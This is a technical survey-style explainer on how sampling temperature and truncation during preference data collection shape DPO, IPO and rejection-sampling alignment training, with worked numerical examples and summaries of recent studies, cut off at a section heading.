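# How sampling temperature during preference data collection shapes what alignment training learns

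## Temperature, preference pairs and the training that uses them

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The sampling temperature (T) is a number that controls how predictable this draw is, with low values giving steady text and high values giving varied text.

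Temperature also affects alignment training, the stage meant to make a model helpful, truthful and safe. This training often uses answers that the model itself has written. A person, a second model or an automatic checker ranks or filters those answers, and the developers train the model on the result. The temperature used to generate the answers affects which ones are available to rank or filter.

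### Scaling a single token

Write z_i for the model's score, or logit, for token i. The probability of drawing that token at temperature T is

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Below 1 the distribution sharpens, and close to 0 the sampler picks the top token every time. Above 1 it flattens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that one can start from the probabilities and get the same result: raise each to the power 1/T and rescale so that they sum to one. That makes a small case easy to check by hand.

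| Token | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.963 | 0.90 | 0.832 |
| B | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.142 |
| C | 0.0016 | 0.01 | 0.026 |

The order of the tokens never changes. Token A loses about a seventh of its probability between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while token C becomes some seventeen times as likely. C stands here for the tail, the many tokens to which the model gives low probability, and the tail is where temperature does most of its work. Small differences also add up over an answer. If all 200 positions of an answer had these odds, C would turn up at least once in 27% of answers at T = 0.7, 87% at T = 1 and more than 99% at T = 1.3. (Real text is less uniform, since the model is nearly certain at many positions.)

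Many systems use truncation, which removes part of the tail before the draw. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes the common rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p measures each token against the most probable one, so a setting of 0.1 drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the favourite. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest.

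Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens at any temperature, but top-p and min-p can keep different ones because they use probabilities that temperature has already changed. With top-p at 0.98, token C is excluded at T = 1, where A and B have a combined probability of 0.99, but included at T = 1.3, where their combined probability is 0.974. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports the same problem in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where top-p and min-p admitted more low-quality tokens as T rose. If the software truncates before applying temperature, which La Rosa gives as the default in the inference program llama.cpp, C is excluded at every temperature. Readers can therefore infer little about the tail from a reported temperature unless the truncation rule is also reported.

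### Scaling tokens and scaling whole answers

Lowering T makes the most probable next tokens more common, but it can make the most probable complete answer less common. Suppose a model begins its answer with "X" 70% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so that each complete answer has probability 0.07. The other 30% of the time it begins with "Y", which has only one ending, so the Y answer is the most probable single answer. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 cuts the Y answer's share from 30% to about 16%, because the temperature is applied to the choice between X and Y regardless of how many endings follow each. Applying the same temperature to complete answers, by squaring each one's probability and rescaling, raises the Y answer's share to about 65%.

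*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that, in general, low-temperature sampling does not draw from the sharpened distribution over whole answers. In a milder example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), sampling at T = 0.5 leaves 0.308 of the probability on answers with an uncertain opening, compared with 0.213 under whole-answer scaling. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon had already called per-token scaling "myopic" in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023). Practitioners use it anyway because scaling whole answers exactly requires summing over every possible answer.

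Raising the temperature can even make whole answers less varied. Mattei and Loureiro build a two-token model in which the first token is almost a coin flip. The slightly less likely outcome leads to a nearly certain second token, and the slightly more likely one leads to another coin flip. Over part of the temperature range, raising the temperature sends more samples down the predictable branch, which lowers the entropy of whole answers (a measure of how spread out their probabilities are). The effect is small and the model is a toy, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models. Still, it means that the variety of a set of answers has to be measured rather than inferred from T.

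### The collection pipeline

The models of LLM-jp-4, built for Japanese and English, offer a complete recent example of how developers turn sampled answers into training data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The developers took prompts, mostly at random, from the data of the previous training stage. That stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
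2. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each prompt at T = 1.0 with top-p 0.95.
3. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Safety prompts had their own scale, from 1 to 5.
4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Together they form a preference pair. For helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other.
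5. They trained the smaller model on about 154,600 such pairs and the larger on about 144,100, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

Temperature directly affects step 2, and the later steps filter its effects. For instance, four near-identical answers will tend to score alike and yield no pair.

Other projects use different temperatures. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also drew four candidates per prompt from the model in training, but at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five at T = 0.8 and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, a model trained to score answers as human raters would. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used a lower temperature, T = 0.2, with top-p 0.9. The contrast within its pairs comes from using different models, typically a large one and a small one, so it needs less random variation.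 Such data are off-policy, meaning that they come from something other than the model in training, while answers from that model are on-policy.

Human labels cost more than extra answers, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes sampling a larger pool of answers and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use a loop in which the latest version of the model generates the next batch of answers.

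In rejection sampling, a simpler variant, the model generates several answers and is then fine-tuned only on the best or the correct ones.

### What each loss does with a bad answer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

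L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here π is the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the policy as it was when training started. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses.

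At the start the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Say that training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41. It would fall exactly as far if the chosen answer stayed put and the rejected one dropped to a quarter of its old probability. DPO rewards the gap between the two, and pushing the bad answer down is one way to widen it. (How hard the push is when the bad answer was improbable to begin with depends on the gradient.)

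Rejection sampling uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winning answer y*:

L_RS = −log π(y*|x) = −Σ_t log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

Rejection sampling trains only on the winning answer, so the losing answers lose probability only insofar as the winner gains some at their expense. Under DPO, a strange, broken answer sampled at high temperature becomes a training signal if the judge ranks it last, whereas rejection sampling discards it.

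Rafailov and colleagues made a similar comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, while DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time at T = 0. The rejected answers evidently carried useful information. The comparison puts rejection sampling at a disadvantage, though, because the better of two summaries is usually worse than the best of many.

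Neither formula includes T. Both losses use the policy's unscaled probabilities, so collection temperature can affect training only by changing which answers are in the data.

### Four settings that are easy to confuse

| Setting | What it controls | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Collection temperature | Sampling of the answers that become training data | 0.2 to 1.0 in the projects above |
| Deployment temperature | Sampling when the trained model serves users or takes a test | Defaults mostly 0.6 to 1.0, according to La Rosa |
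| Judge's temperature | Sampling of the verdicts, where a language model does the judging | 0 or 1 |
| β | How strongly DPO holds the policy to the reference model | 0.01 to 0.5 |

A single training run can use more than one temperature. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the model being trained sampled its answers at T = 1.0, while the judge that scored them ran at T = 0.

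The judge's temperature affects the labels but not the answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons repeatedly. At T = 1 they disagreed with their own majority verdict in 13.3% and 13.9% of trials, and at T = 0 in 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts should be more consistent for pairs with a wide quality gap. Earlier studies that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews found a similar pattern, with judges repeating their verdict more than 95% of the time at T = 0 and as little as 70% at T = 1. The choice of judge can matter more than its temperature. When Muldrew and colleagues ran a check on 50 prompts across a range of temperatures, GPT-4 agreed with itself over 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. An experiment on collection temperature has to hold the judge fixed, or label noise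 may be mistaken for an effect of the answers.

β causes more trouble, because some papers call it a temperature. There is a reason for the name. In the theory behind DPO the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), with r the reward, so β divides rewards much as T divides logits. A large β leaves the ideal policy close to the reference model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, describe it the other way round, with larger values giving stronger updates and smaller ones a tighter hold on the reference. They are right about the first training step, whose size grows with β. But a large β also satisfies the loss after a smaller change in the probabilities, and the theoretical optimum sits nearer the reference. To add to the confusion, Mattei and Loureiro use the letter β for 1/T.

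β is also a serious confounder. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied β and the learning rate together on a model with 4 billion parameters. The best and worst combinations ended about 295 Elo points apart, which corresponds to the best winning some 84% of head-to-head comparisons. The whole gain from DPO was 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point. The best settings also changed with the training data. Two collection temperatures produce two datasets, so a comparison at a single untuned β could favour one of them by luck.

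### Three accounts of hot collection

Collecting answers at a high temperature might change how the trained model behaves, and there are three possible explanations for this.

According to the robustness account, samples drawn at high temperature contain odd turns and small mistakes, and a model trained on them learns to continue sensibly after one. If so, a model trained on data collected at high temperature should lose less quality as deployment temperature rises than the same model trained on data collected at low temperature. Training can change this tolerance. La Rosa found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while Hermes-3-8B, a different post-training of the same base model, lost 19. The two post-training recipes may differ in many ways, so the result does not show that collection temperature caused the difference.

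According to the avoidance account, many rejected answers sampled at high temperature contain tokens from the tail of the distribution. DPO makes these answers less likely, which teaches the model to avoid its own improbable outputs. If so, a model trained on pairs collected at high temperature should put less probability on tail tokens when measured at T = 1. This measurement is needed to tell avoidance from robustness, because a model with a thinner tail would also degrade less at high temperature, even if it had not learned to recover from tail tokens.

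The mismatch account is less favourable to collecting answers at high temperature. On this account, training works best on text like the text the model will produce in use, so answers collected at T = 1.3 are a poor guide to a model that will run at 0.7. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about the gap between the training data and the policy. They started answers with a few tokens from a stronger model and lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 to bring the rest closer to the policy's own most likely output. If the mismatch account extends to deployment, the best deployment temperature should move with the collection temperature.

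Existing results offer only limited evidence, and they conflict. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples answers during training, did worse at summarizing Reddit posts as evaluation temperature fell, probably because PPO had trained at T = 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO did best at T = 0 on the same task. The two studies may disagree because they used different comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with fixed human summaries, while the later study compared trained models with one another, so PPO's score there could have fallen merely because the other models improved more at low temperatures. A proper test of the prediction would score every combination of several collection and deployment temperatures against the same fixed baseline.

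## How temperature changes the candidate answers and the pairs made from them

All three accounts assume that raising the collection temperature changes the candidate answers in a way that matters for training. Some of these changes can be calculated before any training.

### Rare tokens accumulate

In the three-token example, token C has a probability of 1% at T = 1. A 200-token answer contains an average of 0.3 C tokens at T = 0.7, 2 at T = 1 and 5 at T = 1.3. Longer answers are also more likely to contain C. At T = 0.7, it appears at least once in 27% of 200-token answers and 79% of 1,000-token answers.

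A preference pair needs a good answer as well as a bad one, so the chance that the pool contains an answer without C also matters. With five candidates, that chance is over 99% at T = 0.7, 51% at T = 1 and only 2.5% at T = 1.3. At T = 1.3, the chosen answer therefore usually contains rare tokens too. This fits the robustness account, which depends on good answers that recover from an odd token. It complicates the avoidance account, because DPO favours the rare tokens in the chosen answer while penalizing those in the rejected one.

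Real distributions vary by position, and so does the damage that a rare token does. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, define the sampling risk at a given point in an answer as

risk(x) = R(x) − E_v[ R(x, v) ]

where x is the text so far and v is a randomly drawn next token. R is 1 if the model reaches the correct final answer by always picking its top token from there on, and 0 if it does not. They took 100 arithmetic solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got right by picking the top token throughout, and examined the positions where that token was a whole number. In one problem about sports equipment, drawing "30" where the model preferred "20" changed the final answer from 115, which was correct, to 105. The risk was higher where the model's entropy was higher. (Because they started from correct solutions, the test could reveal harm from sampling but no benefit.)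 An unusual adjective would rarely have done the same damage.

Truncation limits the accumulation. With min-p at 0.1, the sampler excludes token C until T reaches about 1.95. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports diversity scores on QASC, a set of science questions. At temperatures up to 1, every truncation rule tested scored between 0.62 and 0.64. At T = 2.0, the score reached 0.98 with a rule that drops tokens below a fixed probability, but only 0.64 with min-p. On this measure, a pool collected at T = 2.0 with min-p is hardly more varied than one collected at T = 0.7. Its answers may still be less accurate, since Troshin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as temperature rose even under the best truncation rule they compared.

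### Wider spread and larger margins

When a reward model ranks the pool, the reward margin is the difference in score between the chosen answer and the rejected one. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of five answers scores μ + 1.16σ on average and the worst μ − 1.16σ, which gives an expected margin of 2.33σ. With only two answers, the expected margin is 1.13σ.

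If a higher temperature makes quality more variable, σ grows and the expected margin grows in proportion. Doubling σ with five samples would give about the same expected margin as drawing 60 samples at the original σ.

The margin can grow even when the chosen answer gets worse. Suppose a higher temperature raises σ from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the mean from 0 to −1 because the answers contain more mistakes. The expected margin grows from 2.3 to 3.5, but the best of five answers falls from 1.16 to 0.74 and the worst falls from −1.16 to −2.74. DPO would receive a pair with a clearer contrast, while rejection sampling, which uses only the best answer, would receive worse data.

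As T approaches 0, σ shrinks and the ranking of candidates becomes arbitrary. A minimum score gap like the one in the LLM-jp-4 recipe would then discard most of the pairs.

Some pipelines discard samples at both extremes. In a small experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) sampled ten continuations from GPT-2 for each of 131 Shakespeare sonnets. They kept only continuations whose character-level similarity to the original was between 60 and 90 out of 100, which removed degenerate text at the low end and near-copies at the high end. The worst remaining continuation became the rejected answer, and Shakespeare's own lines were the chosen one. This left 97 pairs after filtering.

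### Clearer labels on more distinct answers

Judges make fewer mistakes when two answers differ a lot. The best figures come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers and rated how much better the preferred one was. To make the answers more diverse, the developers drew them from two versions of the model and varied the temperature. They trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, and checked how often each agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

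| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Safety model's accuracy | Helpfulness model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The labels on the closest pairs are barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. Of 100 such safety pairs, about 55 would push training in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, a net gain of about 10 pairs. For 100 pairs with a "significantly better" answer, the net gain would be about 89. Human labels have the same weakness, since annotators also agreed more often on distinct pairs.

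The overall accuracies were 64.5% for safety and 63.2% for helpfulness, close to those in the "slightly better" row. Much of the data must therefore have been pairs in which neither answer was clearly better, despite the effort to diversify the answers. The table also cannot show how much of the difference between answers came from temperature, because the two answers usually came from different model versions as well.

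If hotter sampling does produce pairs whose answers differ more clearly, the labels should be more accurate, but the model may learn little from such easy comparisons. For example, a judge will almost never mislabel a pair that sets a sensible answer against gibberish, but the model may already give the gibberish a negligible probability. A pair with a hard negative might be more useful. A hard negative is a rejected answer that the model is likely to produce and that is difficult to tell from a good one, such as a fluent answer with one false claim. Training on these pairs targets mistakes that the model is likely to make in use, but judges also mislabel them most often.

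Touvron and colleagues write that the reward model's accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for the chat model's performance. They also used the annotators' ratings to train the reward model, requiring a larger gap between the two scores when one answer was rated "significantly better" than when the answers were close. This improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easier to separate.

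### Reaching the extremes by drawing more samples

A developer can also get larger margins by drawing more answers at the same temperature. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they fine-tuned themselves and the instruction-tuned version released by the model's developer. Each model answered prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset at T = 0.8, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train each model on the resulting pairs. They evaluated the trained models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2 by length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a baseline, corrected for judges' preference for longer answers.

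The usual method pairs the best answer with the worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this worked well with a few samples and less well with many. The model's win rate before DPO was 23.75%. The middle column below gives the expected gap between the best and worst scores if scores are normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3σ | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.7σ | 46.88% |
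| 60 | 4.6σ | 42.98% |
| 400 | 5.9σ | 42.01% |

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 models in all. The most reliable combination was a chosen answer at μ + 2σ and a rejected one at μ − 2σ. They then repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the win rate varied with the rejected answer as follows.

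| Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% |
| μ | 48.21% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% |

Rejecting an answer nearly as good as the chosen one works badly, as the label data would suggest. Rejecting the very worst answer also scores 7 points lower than rejecting a merely bad one. Results are less sensitive to which answer is chosen. Moving the chosen answer from the best one to μ + 2σ, with the rejected answer at μ − 2σ, raised the win rate slightly, to 50.71%.

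Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, which fits the fact that the best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue that the extreme scores are outliers, and that the DPO loss flattens out at such large margins, leaving little to learn. The argument about the loss is less convincing because their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only probabilities from the policy and the reference model. A large reward margin can flatten the loss only if the two answers are also easy for the policy to separate.

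Another possible explanation, suggested by the jump in the table, is that the worst answers are broken in some unusual way, so a model that learns to avoid them learns little about ordinary mistakes. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 400 answers lies about 3σ below the mean, one standard deviation below the recommended rejected answer. Moving the rejected answer from μ − 2σ to the worst answer loses 7 points, whereas moving it from μ − σ to μ − 2σ makes less than a point of difference.

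In practice, they recommend rejecting the worst of five random answers and choosing the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although its expected score is μ − 1.16σ. The difference hardly matters because the results in the table change little between μ − 2σ and μ. With this rule, performance rose in all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

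The gains are modest compared with the variation between studies. An earlier group's DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used five samples and best-against-worst pairs and reached 48.2%. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23% with the same pairing rule, about 3 points lower, and their 400-sample result of 49.09% is less than a point above the earlier run. They also kept β and the learning rate fixed for each model, although the best values can change with the data.

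The study sampled every answer at T = 0.8, so it does not directly test temperature. Its relevance depends on why rejecting the worst answers harms training. If the cause is how bad those answers are, sampling five answers at a higher temperature carries the same risk, and it would be safer to reject an answer nearer the middle of the pool. If the cause is that they are outliers, a higher temperature may avoid the problem, because a bad answer is fairly typical of a pool of five sampled at high temperature.

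### Different wording or a different approach

So far, "varied" has meant varied in tokens or score, but two answers can differ in both and still solve a problem in the same way. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates surface-level diversity (wording, notation and layout) from approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem count as different approaches if they differ in technique, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. Seventeen annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions. Each pair received two independent labels, which matched for 80% of the pairs.

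Common measures of diversity did much worse at the same task. Small changes such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 were enough to make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches. A high diversity score for answers sampled at high temperature may therefore reflect little more than rewording.

There is a simple reason to expect temperature to affect wording more than approach. A model may settle its approach at one or two tokens, while it draws the wording afresh at every position. Suppose that it opens with algebra rather than geometry at odds of 99 to 1. Raising T from 1 to 1.3 increases the chance of seeing geometry at least once in five answers from 5% to 13%, so most pools still contain only algebra. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves a related limit for temperature applied to whole answers,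 which can never add an answer that the model could not already give or change the order of the answers by probability. (Token-by-token sampling adds no new answers either, but it can change their order.)

Measurements mostly support this account. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that word variety depends strongly on temperature. Variety was too low at 0.5 to 0.7, close to human levels at 1.0, and far too high at 1.1 to 1.3, where the text became nonsensical. Temperature affects meaning less than wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared one model at T = 1.0 and T = 0.6. Diversity at the cooler setting was 18% lower when measured by words, 11% lower by sentence similarity, and only 3% lower by whether answers contradict each other. The cooler setting also used a higher top-p (0.95 instead of 0.7), which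 probably offset part of the cooling.

Temperature also has little effect on the diversity of ideas and algorithms. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising T from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories covered by 990 generated ideas from 22 to 23, and at T = 2.0 the output was often garbled. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) estimated the number of distinct algorithms among correct solutions to programming problems. Human solutions scored 14.27, and the best of 24 models scored 4.84 with ordinary sampling. In three models tested at several temperatures, raising T from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the score, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 added another 0.5. Repeatedly asking the model for a solution unlike its earlier ones added between 1 and 6. These scores rely on an automatic similarity measure that agrees only moderately with stronger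 judges, but for the more capable models, prompting added much more than temperature did.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that in conversations between models, variety of meaning within a conversation was generally greatest at intermediate temperatures and lower at both ends of the range, so raising the temperature does not always increase it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a single model's answers to the same open-ended prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8, even at T = 2.0. But the sampler also used min-p, which can suppress most of the variety that a high temperature would add. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8 because they respond to the same prompt. The original study's pairs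 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained after this correction.

Other methods can change a model's approach more directly than raising the temperature does. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that randomizing how a logic puzzle is presented beat a raised temperature by 12 to 24 points in three models. In a fourth, both raised temperatures tested produced too many invalid answers for a comparison. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model think in a mixture of languages at T = 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English alone at T = 2.0.

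Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, collected four answers to each of 1,833 programming problems that their model could rarely solve. The model solved 42 of the problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 60 at T = 1.5. It solved 155 when asked to plan different approaches first and then write one answer for each. Their models also learned more from the answers with planned approaches than from the high-temperature answers. The paper calls temperature and diversity of approach complementary, and combining them could help further.

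## What the DPO loss learns from improbable answers

Changing the collection temperature changes the preference pairs, but under ideal conditions DPO still reaches the same policy. Real training violates those conditions in several ways, and each lets temperature affect the result.

### When sampling makes no difference

The ideal case uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Every answer i has a score r_i, and judges prefer i to j with probability

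P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j)

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow this model. They assume unlimited data, a policy that can assign any probabilities to answers, and a sampler that can produce any answer.

The proof is short. Write μ_i for the probability of sampling answer i, and Q_ij for the trained policy's estimate of how often i beats j. At the optimum, every answer k satisfies

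Σ_i μ_i (P_ik − Q_ik) = 0

so the policy's errors about k average to zero over the opponents that k meets. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the policy can match every comparison at once. All the errors are then zero, whatever the values of μ. For the converse, suppose that one policy is optimal for every μ. A sampler that draws almost nothing but two answers forces the policy to match that pair exactly. The same argument applies to every pair, so a single set of scores must explain all the preferences.

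Human preferences often break this rule. People may prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its tone and C to A for its accuracy, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. DPO then can't fit all three comparisons fully, and it fits the ones that appear most often in the training data best.

Sampling also matters when data are limited, even under Bradley-Terry. Suppose a sampler draws answers A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Of 1,000 independently drawn pairs, about 15 compare B with C, and about 665 are useless because they contain the same answer twice. Drawing the three answers with equal probability gives about 222 comparisons of B with C and 333 useless pairs, which allows a much more precise estimate of the gap between B and C.

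Truncation breaks the condition that every answer can appear. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, point out that DPO has no direct signal for raising the probability of a good answer that is missing from the comparisons. So if top-p always removes an unusual token, training may never raise the probability of a good answer that begins with it.

### Three answers sampled in two ways

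Identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, depends on sampling even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. It is easier to analyse because its optimum has a formula, which Chen and colleagues write as

π* ∝ π_ref · softmax(βPμ)

where softmax is the exponentiate-and-rescale step that turns logits into probabilities. Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so a larger value lets the policy move further from the reference model. The term Pμ lists each answer's average win rate against an opponent drawn from the sampler. If the reference model is uniform, the log-odds of one answer over another are simply β times the difference between their win rates.

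In this invented example, which is not from the paper, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. The reference is uniform and β is 4. An answer ties with a copy of itself, which counts as a win rate of 0.5, so A's average win rate under the concentrated sampler above is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 55.25%. B's is 36% and C's is 8%. The log-odds of A over B are therefore 4 × (0.5525 − 0.36) = 0.77.

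The table compares this sampler with one that draws the three answers equally often. It also gives the DPO solutions, with β = 1, for the same preferences and for a variant in which A beats C only 80% of the time.

| Loss | A beats C | Sampling of A, B and C | Log-odds, A over B | Log-odds, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 95% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| IPO | 95% | Even | 0.60 | 1.40 |
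| DPO | 95% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| DPO | 95% | Even | 0.83 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 80% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 80% | Even | 0.49 | 1.51 |

With IPO, concentrated sampling separates the two good answers more than even sampling does, but it lowers the probability of the bad answer, C, less. C ends at 9.4% under concentrated sampling and 8.0% under even sampling.

DPO's result hardly changes in the 95% case because the preferences almost exactly fit a Bradley-Terry model: scores that fit the first two win rates predict that A beats C 95.5% of the time. In the 80% case, no scores fit all three win rates, and DPO shows the same pattern as IPO, but more strongly. The concentrated sampler rarely compares B with C, so DPO fits the gap between them poorly.

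Theorem 10 of Chen and colleagues explains the IPO results. It applies when preferences follow a consistent ranking and the better answer's winning margin never shrinks as two answers get further apart in that ranking. For any two answers, the better one's advantage against an opponent is how much higher its win rate is than the other's. Opponents are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the average advantage over the first few opponents, however many are counted, is never below the average over all of them, moving the sampler towards better answers widens the gap between the two answers. A's advantage over B is 20, 20 and 5 percentage points against A, B and C, so the condition holds. B's advantage over C is 25, 40 and 40 points, so the condition fails, and in this case the gap happens to narrow.

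They also show that the condition holds for any two good answers in a setting that resembles language generation. In this setting, there are a few good answers and a very large number of bad ones, each good answer beats each bad one at least 89% of the time, and the good answers' scores are not too close. Lowering the collection temperature would sharpen the policy's choice among the good answers if the model already gives better answers higher probability.

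For DPO they state a weaker result, that making sampling slightly more even always reduces a weighted average of the gaps. This fails under Bradley-Terry, where the gaps do not change, and in the table's 80% case, where making the concentrated sampler slightly more even increases the average. Whether flatter sampling makes the DPO policy more or less extreme therefore depends on the preferences.

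### The push on each answer

These results describe where DPO would end up if it trained for ever. Developers stop much earlier, so the path matters as well, and the gradient of the loss determines the path:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Here m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, β times the gap between the two log-ratios. Training moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. Both log-probabilities get the same weight, βσ(−m). At the start m is 0, so σ(−m) is one half. It has fallen to a third in the earlier example, where β = 0.5 and training had doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's.

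The weight DPO gives each preference pair depends on how far the answers' probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not on how probable the answers were to begin with. A rejected answer that the model would produce once in a billion samples gets the same initial weight as one it would produce once in ten. DPO can also keep increasing the margin between the chosen and rejected answers by making an already improbable rejected answer even less probable. Lowering its probability from one in a billion to one in a billion billion makes no practical difference to what users see, but adds as much to the margin as lowering it from near certainty to one in a billion.

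What this push does to other answers depends on the softmax. Suppose that training takes a step of size η to lower the log-probability of token y at one position. The logits change by

Δz_y = −η(1 − p_y)

Δz_i = +ηp_i for every other token i

The logit of a rare token gets almost the full downward push, because 1 − p_y is close to 1. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. The earlier three-token example, with A at 90%, B at 9% and C at 1%, gives the following results for a single step with η = 1.

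| Rejected token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| C | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.16% |
| B | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.45% |
| A | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |

When C is the rejected token, its probability can fall by at most one percentage point. A's probability still rises by 5.6 points, most of which come from B, even though B wasn't rejected. The resulting distribution is close to the original model's at T = 0.7. Rejecting A instead flattens the distribution slightly.

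### The squeezing effect

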